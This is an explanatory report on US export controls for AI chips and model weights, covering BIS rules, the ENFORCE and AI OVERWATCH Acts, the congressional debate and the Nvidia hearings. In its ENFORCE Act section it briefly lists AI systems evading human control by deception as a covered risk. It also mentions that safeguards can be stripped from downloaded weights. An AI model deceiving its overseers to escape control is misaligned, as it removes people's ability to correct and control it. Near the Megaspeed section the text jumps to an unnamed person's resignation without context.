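# The US Congress, Chinese progress in frontier AI, and export restrictions

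## Frontier models, export law and the powers of Congress

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The United States has long applied them to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and in October 2022 it extended them to the most advanced chips for training artificial intelligence. China is the main target. Many members of Congress believe that Chinese developers are only months behind the best American models and that tighter export limits will preserve the lead. An opposing camp wants American companies to sell their chips and models widely abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted a leading American model itself. In early December 2026 chip restrictions were about to enter the annual defence bill.

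Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, typically keep theirs on servers inside the United States and let customers use them over the internet. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them.

### What there is to export

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, first tried to control models with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which describes how developers make them. Engineers first design the model's structure and write it in code. They then train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while algorithms adjust its internal numbers, called model weights,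 until the output, meaningless at first, becomes useful. After training, anyone who has the file of weights can run the model.

The weights are the expensive part of a model to produce. BIS estimated that the most advanced ones take thousands of specialised chips several months or more, yet anyone with basic computing equipment can copy the finished file and send it anywhere. Having the file also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping someone build, say, a biological weapon.

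A company can export AI in different ways. It can ship chips or the servers that contain them, send a model's weights, or ship the machines that make chips, such as the lithography and etching tools that pattern silicon wafers. It can also keep all of these at home and sell only their use. A customer abroad may send questions to a model over the internet and receive answers, which is called application programming interface (API) access. A customer may also rent computing power, or compute, in someone else's data centre and train a model there. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes such remote access to chips as use of their computing power without delivery of any hardware, software or technology to the customer.

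Export law was developed for things that move, and it fits these cases unevenly. A shipment of chips has a destination, and a file of weights has at least a recipient. But Reddie (2026) pointed out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that with API access, the weights never leave American territory and only the capability crosses the border. BIS used to advise cloud companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale).

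### How an export control works

The governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), empowers the President to control dual-use exports. It leaves most of the details to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces. For example, ECRA allows the government to require a licence for chip exports, and the EAR specify which chips need one for which countries.

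Each item on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090. A chip falls into the top bracket of 3A090 if it scores at least 4,800 on "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, or at least 1,600 with enough computing power for its area. An exporter can usually work out from the ECCN and the destination whether it needs a licence.

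Officials judge export licence applications under a review policy published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and that policy can matter as much as the licence requirement. In January 2026, the BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still needed a licence, but approval became more likely. One condition published in the Federal Register capped a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume it ships to US customers.

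Other controls depend on what the buyer will do or who the buyer is. Under an end-use control in force since November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Entity List names particular organisations, and a sale to a listed Chinese firm may need a licence even if the same sale to an unlisted one would not. A foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, so a chip made in a Taiwanese factory with American tools can need a licence from Washington. Cremean's law-review article on ECRA (2026) attributes the act's overseas reach to these controls.

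BIS can also act without a public rule by telling a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for specified exports. The Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026, to Anthropic, which imposed export controls on two named models, was also addressed to one company. Export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a laboratory in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer on its staff, the law treats the disclosure as an export to China, known as a "deemed export".

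### What Congress can do, and what it has left to Commerce

Congress wrote ECRA and can amend it in two ways. It can put restrictions into the statute, as the *AI OVERWATCH Act* would by requiring a licence for chips sold to "countries of concern". An administration that preferred to sell could not then repeal the requirement by regulation. Alternatively, Congress can expand the department's powers and let officials decide whether to use them.

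Without passing legislation, committees can hold hearings and question officials and company executives. ECRA also requires the Commerce Department to give licence applications and related information to a committee with jurisdiction when its chairman or senior minority member requests them, although the committee must normally not disclose confidential business information. Members can thus learn what Commerce has approved, but they cannot veto it this way.

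Congress often passes bills that might never get a vote of their own by adding them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill that it treats as essential to pass. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) became law this way, as part of the NDAA for the 2019 fiscal year.

Several committees share responsibility for the subject. Export-control bills go to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. The House Select Committee on China (the Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party) investigates and publicises its findings but cannot send a bill to the floor, so its leaders sponsor bills that go to other committees. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes the government's AI testing body, the Center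 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Congress has left the executive to decide which items are controlled, at what threshold, for which countries and under what review policy. It also exempted export rules from most of the ordinary procedure for making regulations. BIS has used this exemption to issue its larger chip rules as "interim final" rules, which can take effect before the public has commented. The act's stated aims can conflict. It directs BIS to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of American security, but it also calls American technological leadership a matter of national security, so supporters of tighter controls and supporters of wider sales can both quote it.

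### From chips to model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first AI controls on October 7, 2022, requiring a licence to send China advanced chips, computers containing them and certain machines for making them. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restated the purpose, which was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, including weapons design, military planning and the tracking of citizens. The 2023 revision also extended the controls to more countries and to companies with Chinese parents wherever they operated. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and more chipmaking equipment.

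These controls did not cover finished models. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), BIS lacked "the clear legal authority to control the transfer of the AI systems themselves", and a leading American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the committee, introduced a bill to give BIS that authority on May 8, 2024. His co-sponsors included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the China committee.

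The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), as introduced, would have let the President require a licence to export a "covered artificial intelligence system", a term that expressly included model weights. The term covered any system that showed high performance, or could foreseeably be modified to show it, at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security. Examples in the bill included making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier to obtain, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control by deception. A system with such abilities was covered even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from reaching them. The Commerce Department would have had a year to replace this interim definition with its own.

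Besides exports, the licensing power extended to services relating to a covered system and to activities by Americans anywhere that might support the design, use or operation of such a system. The committee gave the example of an American researcher working in a Chinese laboratory, but the wording also looks broad enough to cover selling access to such a system over the internet.

House Foreign Affairs approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 3 on May 22, 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), but it never became law. McCaul had argued for it on the grounds that BIS lacked clear authority. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* instead described the bill as imposing no controls and only clarifying that existing authority extended to the weights of covered systems. If that is right, BIS lost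 little when the bill died, but if BIS really lacked the power, any later control on a model has a doubtful legal basis.

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule. It relied on ECRA as it stood and did not wait for Congress to settle the point. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) called the rule's provisions on models the first export controls on AI models. Much of the rule concerned chips, for which it set a worldwide licence requirement, with generous exceptions for 18 close partners such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan and quantity limits for most other countries. It controlled models through a new list entry, ECCN 4E091.

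The entry covered the weights of closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if training had used 10^26 or more computational operations. The total included later fine-tuning but not data collection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose this measure as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and saw no point in a lower figure, since weaker models were already on servers around the world and foreign suppliers offered them too. A compute threshold has an advantage over the capability test in the ENFORCE Act, because developers set their compute budget before training begins and so know early whether the control will apply. But the threshold becomes a worse proxy over time. BIS acknowledged in the same document that better algorithms were giving closed developers more capability from the same computing resources, and it promised to consider other measures.

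BIS would presume denial of licence applications for most of the world. It reasoned that one leak could make a model permanently impossible to recall. A licence exception applied in the partner countries if the weights went into secure facilities. The control also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on chips subject to American rules. BIS was lenient on deemed exports, and companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country needed no licence to let their own foreign employees work with the weights.

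Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold, judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and concluded that "for now" the benefits to researchers and small firms outweighed the risks. It drew on earlier advice from the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, to monitor open models and keep the option to restrict them later. Developers could also train a published model further without coming under the control, if the extra training used no more than 25 per cent of the original operations or 2×10^25 operations, whichever was higher.

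A further exemption covered closed models that were no more capable than the best published model, on the reasoning that nobody would steal a model when they could download one at least as good. The capability level at which the control began therefore depended on what other developers released. BIS's description of the exemption did not require the published model to be American, so a strong enough open release from a Chinese laboratory would have freed American closed models that were no more capable from the licence requirement.

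BIS also imposed "no new restrictions" on customers abroad who used even the most advanced models through an API. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the conditions for approved data centres, under which API access would become prohibited only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computers inside the United States.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. Their obligations were to begin on May 15, 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS, under the Trump administration, told its enforcement officials that month not to enforce the rule and promised a formal rescission and a replacement. No court therefore had to decide whether ECRA supports a control on model weights. The entry remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS rescinded the rule in the remote-access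 regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight, that regulation removed the provision on weights from abroad and ECCN 4E091, whose heading by then referred to "Super Intelligence (SI)" weights, using the government's new term for what it had called AI. Export law now has no list entry written for model weights, although the Commerce Department had restricted one developer's models by letter before the entry was removed.

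## The case in Congress for tighter controls

While BIS was writing and then dropping a control on models, Congress focused mainly on chips. Members who want tighter limits argue that Chinese developers are close behind American ones, and that the country that leads in AI will gain a military, intelligence and cyber advantage. They also argue that China lacks advanced chips more than anything else, and that American companies design the best ones. They conclude that the United States should stop selling those chips to China and close the routes by which Chinese companies get them anyway.

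### The argument and its premises

In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, describes an "AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party that depends on advanced chips and whose winner "will determine the future of global military superiority". Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls AI chips "the cutting edge of warfare" in w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026). He objects that Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, wants to sell millions of them to Chinese military companies.

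John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee on China, worries most about evasion. He says in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) that China "will buy what it can and steal the rest", and that it is trying to train models on chips it rents through American cloud companies. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also favors tighter controls. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes him accusing President Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Michael McCaul had already extended the argument from chips to finished models with the ENFORCE Act.

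The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced in December 2025, would turn these premises into tests that officials must apply. BIS could approve a chip sale to China only after certifying that it would not reduce the American advantage in total installed computing power. This test is based on the premise that the American lead depends on how much computing power each country has. BIS would also have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support Chinese military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. If the buyer's country has a policy of fusing military and civilian technology, or a law obliging people to assist its security services, BIS would have to explain how the licence conditions address these risks. This requirement reflects doubt that chips sold to a civilian company in China can stay in civilian use.

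The case for tighter controls depends mostly on the claim that China lacks chips. If Chinese factories could soon make enough good ones, American companies would lose sales to a ban that achieved little. Mast's bill orders a study of this question. The Director of National Intelligence would have to determine whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, and estimate what China could do in AI with only its own. BIS would have to refuse every licence until two weeks after the resulting strategy reached Congress, so sales would stop before the study had examined whether stopping them works.

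The claim that Chinese models are close to American ones does not clearly support tighter controls, because Chinese developers came close while the chip controls introduced in October 2022 were in force. Supporters infer that evasion and loopholes have weakened the controls, but someone who doubts that chips matter so much could cite the same closeness as evidence that the controls do not work.

### What Congress had as evidence that China is close

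Alarm in Congress dates from January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step and performed near the level of OpenAI's comparable model on many tests. Moolenaar's committee investigated the company and reported its conclusions in April. It found that DeepSeek had very probably trained its model on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and that it relied on Nvidia chips, reportedly including some that the export rules restricted.

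These findings concern how DeepSeek caught up and do not measure how far behind it was. They can still support the case for tighter controls, because a developer that came close by using American chips and the outputs of American models should fall back if it loses access to them. But this inference depends on the allegations being true, and the committee could not inspect DeepSeek's computers or training data.

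Concern about DeepSeek led directly to one law. Section 1532 of the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year names DeepSeek in what AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls the first statutory ban on specific foreign AI products by the US government. The ban limits what Americans may use but does not limit the chips that a Chinese developer can buy.

By the time the Senate Banking Committee held its hearing on AI on June 11, 2026, members of both parties took the contest with China for granted. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, said the country could not afford to let China "gain a technological edge", as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Banks told the same hearing that no contest mattered more for America's future. Both senators described what the United States would lose by falling behind, but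 neither statement says how long its lead is. Whether that lead is three months or two years would matter a good deal to anyone deciding how much trade to give up for it.

### Where the parties differ

Republican sponsors usually present the bills as support for the President. In WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks says his bill writes Trump's own restrictions on the most advanced chips into law. This description is accurate for the newest chips, which Trump has repeatedly said China should not have. But it leaves out that Mast introduced the House bill after Trump approved sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reports.

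Democrats openly blame the administration. Schumer called Trump the first president to negotiate away export controls to China. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said in September 2026 that Congress should set the policy by statute, so that it would not depend on talks between the two governments that technology executives attend. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" under President Biden and that Trump had imposed the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

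Warren's argument also differs from the Republican one that Scott made, because it does not depend on there being a race that the United States could lose. Scott opened the December hearing by saying that there would be a winner in "the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren said in her opening statement that the United States should rein in the unlimited development of AI at home. Whatever people thought of that, she continued, she had met no American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Her argument would hold even if Chinese models were years behind or racing were a mistake.

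She also alleged corruption, suggesting that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had obtained favourable treatment through donations to Trump's inauguration and other causes. She pointed to Nvidia shares that Trump and the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly hold. She also said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. If she meant the H200 and similar chips that Commerce had licensed, she overstated the sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 of these chips by May 2026, but that none had shipped by then.

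Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, makes the Democratic complaint in more legal terms. In the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she argues that the Export Control Reform Act already gives the Commerce Department the authority and the responsibility to stop these chips, and that the department refused to close a known loophole for chips that Chinese companies use abroad. She also writes that it resisted warnings from the Treasury, State and Defense departments about a suspect customer. If she is right, giving Commerce another discretionary power would achieve little, which helps explain why the main bill contains prohibitions and deadlines. Republicans who trust the current President more can support the bill because it would also bind his successors.

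### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Accounts of this bill conflict, partly because it has changed several times. Mast's original version borrowed from the law on arms sales, which requires the executive to notify Congress of large sales abroad and gives Congress a period to object. BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees each licence application for China and the other "countries of concern", with the quantity, buyer, conditions and certifications, and wait at least 30 days. If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale in that time, BIS could not issue the licence.

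This power would be hard to use, although some press accounts describe it simply as a power to block exports. A joint resolution becomes law only if the President signs it or two-thirds of each chamber votes to override his veto. A President whose own department had just proposed a sale would seldom sign, so opponents would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers within 30 days. The bill's immediate effects would have come from other provisions, which cancelled existing licences to sell covered chips to China and froze new ones until the strategy was ready.

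The same bill would have made some exports easier by letting American companies that met security standards ship chips without a licence to data centres they owned and controlled outside the countries of concern. Each company would have had to keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States, and investors from countries of concern could have owned no more than 10 per cent of the company. Supporters wanted allies, but not China, to build on American technology.

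The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Mast had scheduled the vote over the objections of David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser (*House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*). A source quoted in that article thought a coordinated media campaign against the bill had raised its chances.

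Banks introduced a Senate version on April 30, 2026, with Warren, Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. Its licensing procedure kept the 30-day notice but left out the joint resolution. The notice period would be 60 days for notices sent between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is often away. The committees would learn of each sale in advance and could question officials about it, but the procedure gave them no special way to stop it.

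The Senate bill included an outright ban on the most capable chips, according to FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group. It classed data-centre chips by the measure of processing performance used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Chips scoring 4,800 or more were "covered", and BIS could license them after the required notice and certifications. Those scoring 21,000 or more were "restricted" and fell under the ban. The ban therefore included Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not the H200, which is a generation older.

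Another clause lowered the threshold for restricted chips to 4,800 for any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026. Nvidia had responded to earlier controls by designing chips for China that fell just below the limits. Under this clause, it could still seek licences for the H200 but not for a new chip scoring 20,000, so China would be left with an ageing product as chips improved.

The length of the ban is less clear. The version senators put forward in July 2026 shortened it from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that the Office of Sen. Jim Banks republished. Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1 that the latest version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Congressional leaders approved the text a few days later, and reporter Maggie Eastland then put the length of the ban at "at least 18 months".

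Eastland's account is later and covers the negotiated version, so it is the better guide until Congress publishes the text. The two accounts may also be compatible. Banks's April bill barred BIS from changing the technical definition of a restricted chip until 24 months after the administration sent Congress its AI strategy. Even then, BIS would have to consult the committees and win a majority on an interagency export committee. If the final text sets a similar restriction for 18 months, the ban might never expire, but officials could narrow it after that period. However, Banks's July summary said that the bill extends Trump's policy "for 18 months", which sounds more like an expiry date.

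### Smuggled chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power

A ban on sales to China leaves other ways of getting chips, which separate bills address. The Chip Security Act, which Cotton sponsors in the Senate, concerns chips sold legally to one country that then turn up in another. It would require advanced chips to have a location-tracking mechanism and exporters to tell the government if a chip had left its intended destination or been tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call. The version under negotiation in December would also accept inventory monitoring, Eastland reported.

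Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. But the requirement covers only some customers, and Nvidia could withdraw it, which it could not do with a statute.

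If China cannot buy American chips, it has more reason to make its own. The MATCH Act is meant to slow that effort by restricting China's access to chipmaking machines. Ricketts, a Nebraska senator, introduced it with Schumer, the Idaho Republican Jim Risch and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. The leading makers of these machines include ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, so restricting American companies alone would not be enough. The bill would give the Commerce and State departments a set period to negotiate matching controls with allies. If an ally did not adopt them, the United States would apply its own licensing rules to that ally's companies.

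The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened a provision that would have barred ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. Eastland reported that the companies would now need American permission instead. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a refusal could reduce the output of factories that China has already equipped.

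Chinese AI companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where buying the chips was legal. The November 2026 end-use control covers chips shipped to such data centres and, in some cases, chips already there. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would go further and let Commerce require licences for the remote access itself if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill is not among the three that Eastland lists in the defence package, but the OVERWATCH Act now has its own provisions on remote access, with the support of Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

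In June 2026, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed another measure, covering data centres in the United States. It would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and determine whether specified foreign entities were using these data centres to train AI models. Gottheimer argued that adversaries should not be able to rent technology that the law bars them from buying.

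### How the bills reached the defence bill

Banks had tried this route before with his GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of that year's defence bill, but the two chambers dropped it when they negotiated the final text, after Nvidia led lobbying against it with White House support. Banks says the administration adopted the act's core principles in its January 2026 rule on the H200.

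By July 14, 2026, the Senate's defence bill was due to include the OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts in its manager's amendment, a package of additions that senior senators agree in advance. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three. Beijing objected within days, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Senate then made no progress on the bill for months, for reasons that had little to do with chips. Democrats blocked debate on it because of its cost and the Iran war, and leaders postponed it until after the November elections.

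Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a large Nvidia customer, has faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

He resigned on November 12, after the newspaper reported a second alleged affair, with an Nvidia executive. The board said on November 17 that it did not intend to bring him back. It reversed itself by November 23, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed directors to reinstate him.

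The *Times* also reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce, which then passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the agency had followed proper procedure. On November 23, the day of Huang's return, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

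House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1 and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Mast accused Huang of "a willful blindness" to the link between his chips and national security, and Moolenaar said Nvidia's conduct had endangered the American lead in AI, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports.

*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the public Senate hearing on December 3 he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the law. In November 2025, he had told Bloomberg that the company had found no diversion of its chips. But according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he testified that Teter had stopped Nvidia from selling to Megaspeed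 in June 2025, though he could not recall when he learned of it.

Banks also asked Huang about the GAIN AI Act. Huang had just said that the best chips should go to American companies, which was the bill's purpose, and Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill. Huang replied that he did not know its details. Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members, and the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on December 17.

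Scott had approved the three bills shortly before he opened the hearing. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach them to the final defence package and needed only his consent, according to Eastland's sources. The package still had to pass both chambers. Eastland expected its text within days and noted that Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### The fear of China and the scandal

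The bills predate the scandal. Both lopsided House committee votes took place by March 2026, and senior senators had accepted all three measures by July, more than three months before the first report about Alice Huang. Mast wrote the main bill, the OVERWATCH Act, in response to Trump's decision on the H200, not to a new Chinese model. Members thought that decision dangerous because they believed China was close, but they were legislating against the administration's move towards selling.

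The scandal probably improved the bills' chance of surviving the final negotiations, where opposition from Nvidia and the White House had defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier despite its Senate support. The defence bill that the House passed in 2026 contained nothing comparable to the Senate's chip ban. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that by early December Nvidia had lost much of its standing in Congress and had signalled that it might accept some limits. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions.

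The scandal was probably not the only thing that helped the bills, because other events in November also gave members reasons to support them. Democrats won both chambers in the elections on November 3, so Republicans who resisted the bills in December might have faced harsher ones in January. On November 19, Mast released records of the chip sales that Commerce had approved, including sales to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Members could object to those approvals regardless of what they thought of Huang's private life. According to Eastland's sources, the final bills underwent "minimal" changes, so the scandal had little effect on their substance.

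## The case for selling American AI technology abroad

Nvidia, the White House and the main technology trade associations agree with the bills' sponsors that the United States should lead the world in AI, but disagree about how foreign sales affect that lead. In their view, American companies stay ahead by supplying everyone else, and a customer they turn away will buy from a competitor. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, argued against the AI Diffusion Rule in a January 2025 statement, reprinted by The FPS Review, that "America wins through innovation, competition and by sharing our technologies with the world". Six months later Jensen Huang compared American technology to the dollar, which the whole world uses, and said he wanted "the American tech stack to be the global standard", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. The "stack" is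 everything an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

Few supporters of exports want to sell China everything. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that Nvidia supports export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first" (The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025)). The Trump administration still withholds Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China. The dispute is mainly about powerful chips that are no longer the newest.

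### Dependence on American chips

AI developers write and tune their software for the chips they have, so those who use Nvidia's chips and its programming platform, CUDA, have to rewrite and retest a good deal of code to switch to another maker's. Chinese developers have less reason to do that work as long as they can buy from Nvidia. Their dependence would also give Washington some leverage, because it could later cut off the supply.

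Selling chips to China will keep customers there only if the chips are good enough. Huang said in December 2025 that Nvidia could not sell China degraded chips because the Chinese "won't accept that", and that it should offer the most competitive chips it could. As Chinese chips improve, Nvidia would need permission to sell better and better ones to keep its customers, and the argument includes no point at which the government should refuse.

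David Feith, a former technology director at the National Security Council who favours tighter controls, doubts that sales can keep China dependent on American technology. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) points out that China sought self-reliance and built up its solar, battery, high-speed rail and drone industries even though it faced no comparable American export controls. He also thinks market share in China is the wrong measure of American success, because a sale that helps Nvidia may hurt other American companies. Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips to train better models and build cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries.

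### A market for Huawei

Supporters of exports also argue that if Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, the telecoms company that is its main Chinese rival in AI chips. Those sales would fund Huawei's research and give it customers who find the faults in its products, which it may eventually sell abroad. Huang told Trump and Republican senators in December 2025 that restricting Nvidia's sales would only benefit companies such as Huawei. AMD, the other large American designer of AI chips, also warned that tighter controls could speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

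Feith replies that relaxing controls "would not prevent Chinese indigenization – it would subsidize it". His examples from other industries support the first half better than the second. They show that China builds its own industries even when it can buy from abroad, but they do not show that a ban leaves the pace unchanged. A company that has lost its supplier has a reason to help a local one improve. How much this matters depends on how many good chips Huawei can make, because it cannot take over orders it cannot fill.

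### Revenue for American research

Companies also argue that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, made this argument to the Senate Banking Committee on behalf of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose 80 member companies include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. He cited an industry figure that about three-quarters of American semiconductor sales in 2023 were outside the United States.

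That figure covers every kind of chip and every foreign country, so it is little help in estimating what a ban on selling AI chips to China would cost. In April 2025 Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion when the government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. But H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Roll Call reports. A ban would take away little of Nvidia's present revenue but might close off a large future market. Growth in that market would also give China more computing power.

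Selling American AI technology to countries other than China is much less controversial. Flynn asked Congress to write into law the American AI Exports Program, a Commerce Department scheme to promote American AI abroad. He said the program was meant to reduce the use of Chinese AI in other countries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) asked for a long-term renewal of the Export-Import Bank, which helps finance American exports of all kinds. The OVERWATCH Act's sponsors also want allies to buy American chips.

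### Whether foreign buyers trust American products

The fourth argument is that companies outside China that build their business on American chips or models need to trust Washington not to spy on them or switch the technology off. In August 2025, after some policymakers had suggested putting remote "kill switches" in exported chips, Nvidia replied that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Hackers could also get in through such a backdoor.

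ITI uses this argument against the tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act. Flynn accepted that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but he objected to a government mandate, which he said would suggest that Washington was taking more control of American technology. He noted that the European Union was already considering whether it relied too much on foreign cloud services, partly because it feared an American kill switch.

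A location report cannot turn a chip off, so the bill would not create the power these customers fear most. But they may not trust Washington to stop at location reports. Flynn testified on June 11, 2026, that allies' worries about American technology were unfounded. The next day, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter restricting two models, which gave foreign customers more reason to worry.

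### The decision to sell the H200

The administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August, Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for approval. In December he allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers in China" and wrote that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

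The payment raised a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. According to *Nvidia's China Shipments Hit New Hurdle* (Sri, 2026), officials were still looking in March 2026 for an arrangement that would not resemble an export tax. The payment also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales that it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

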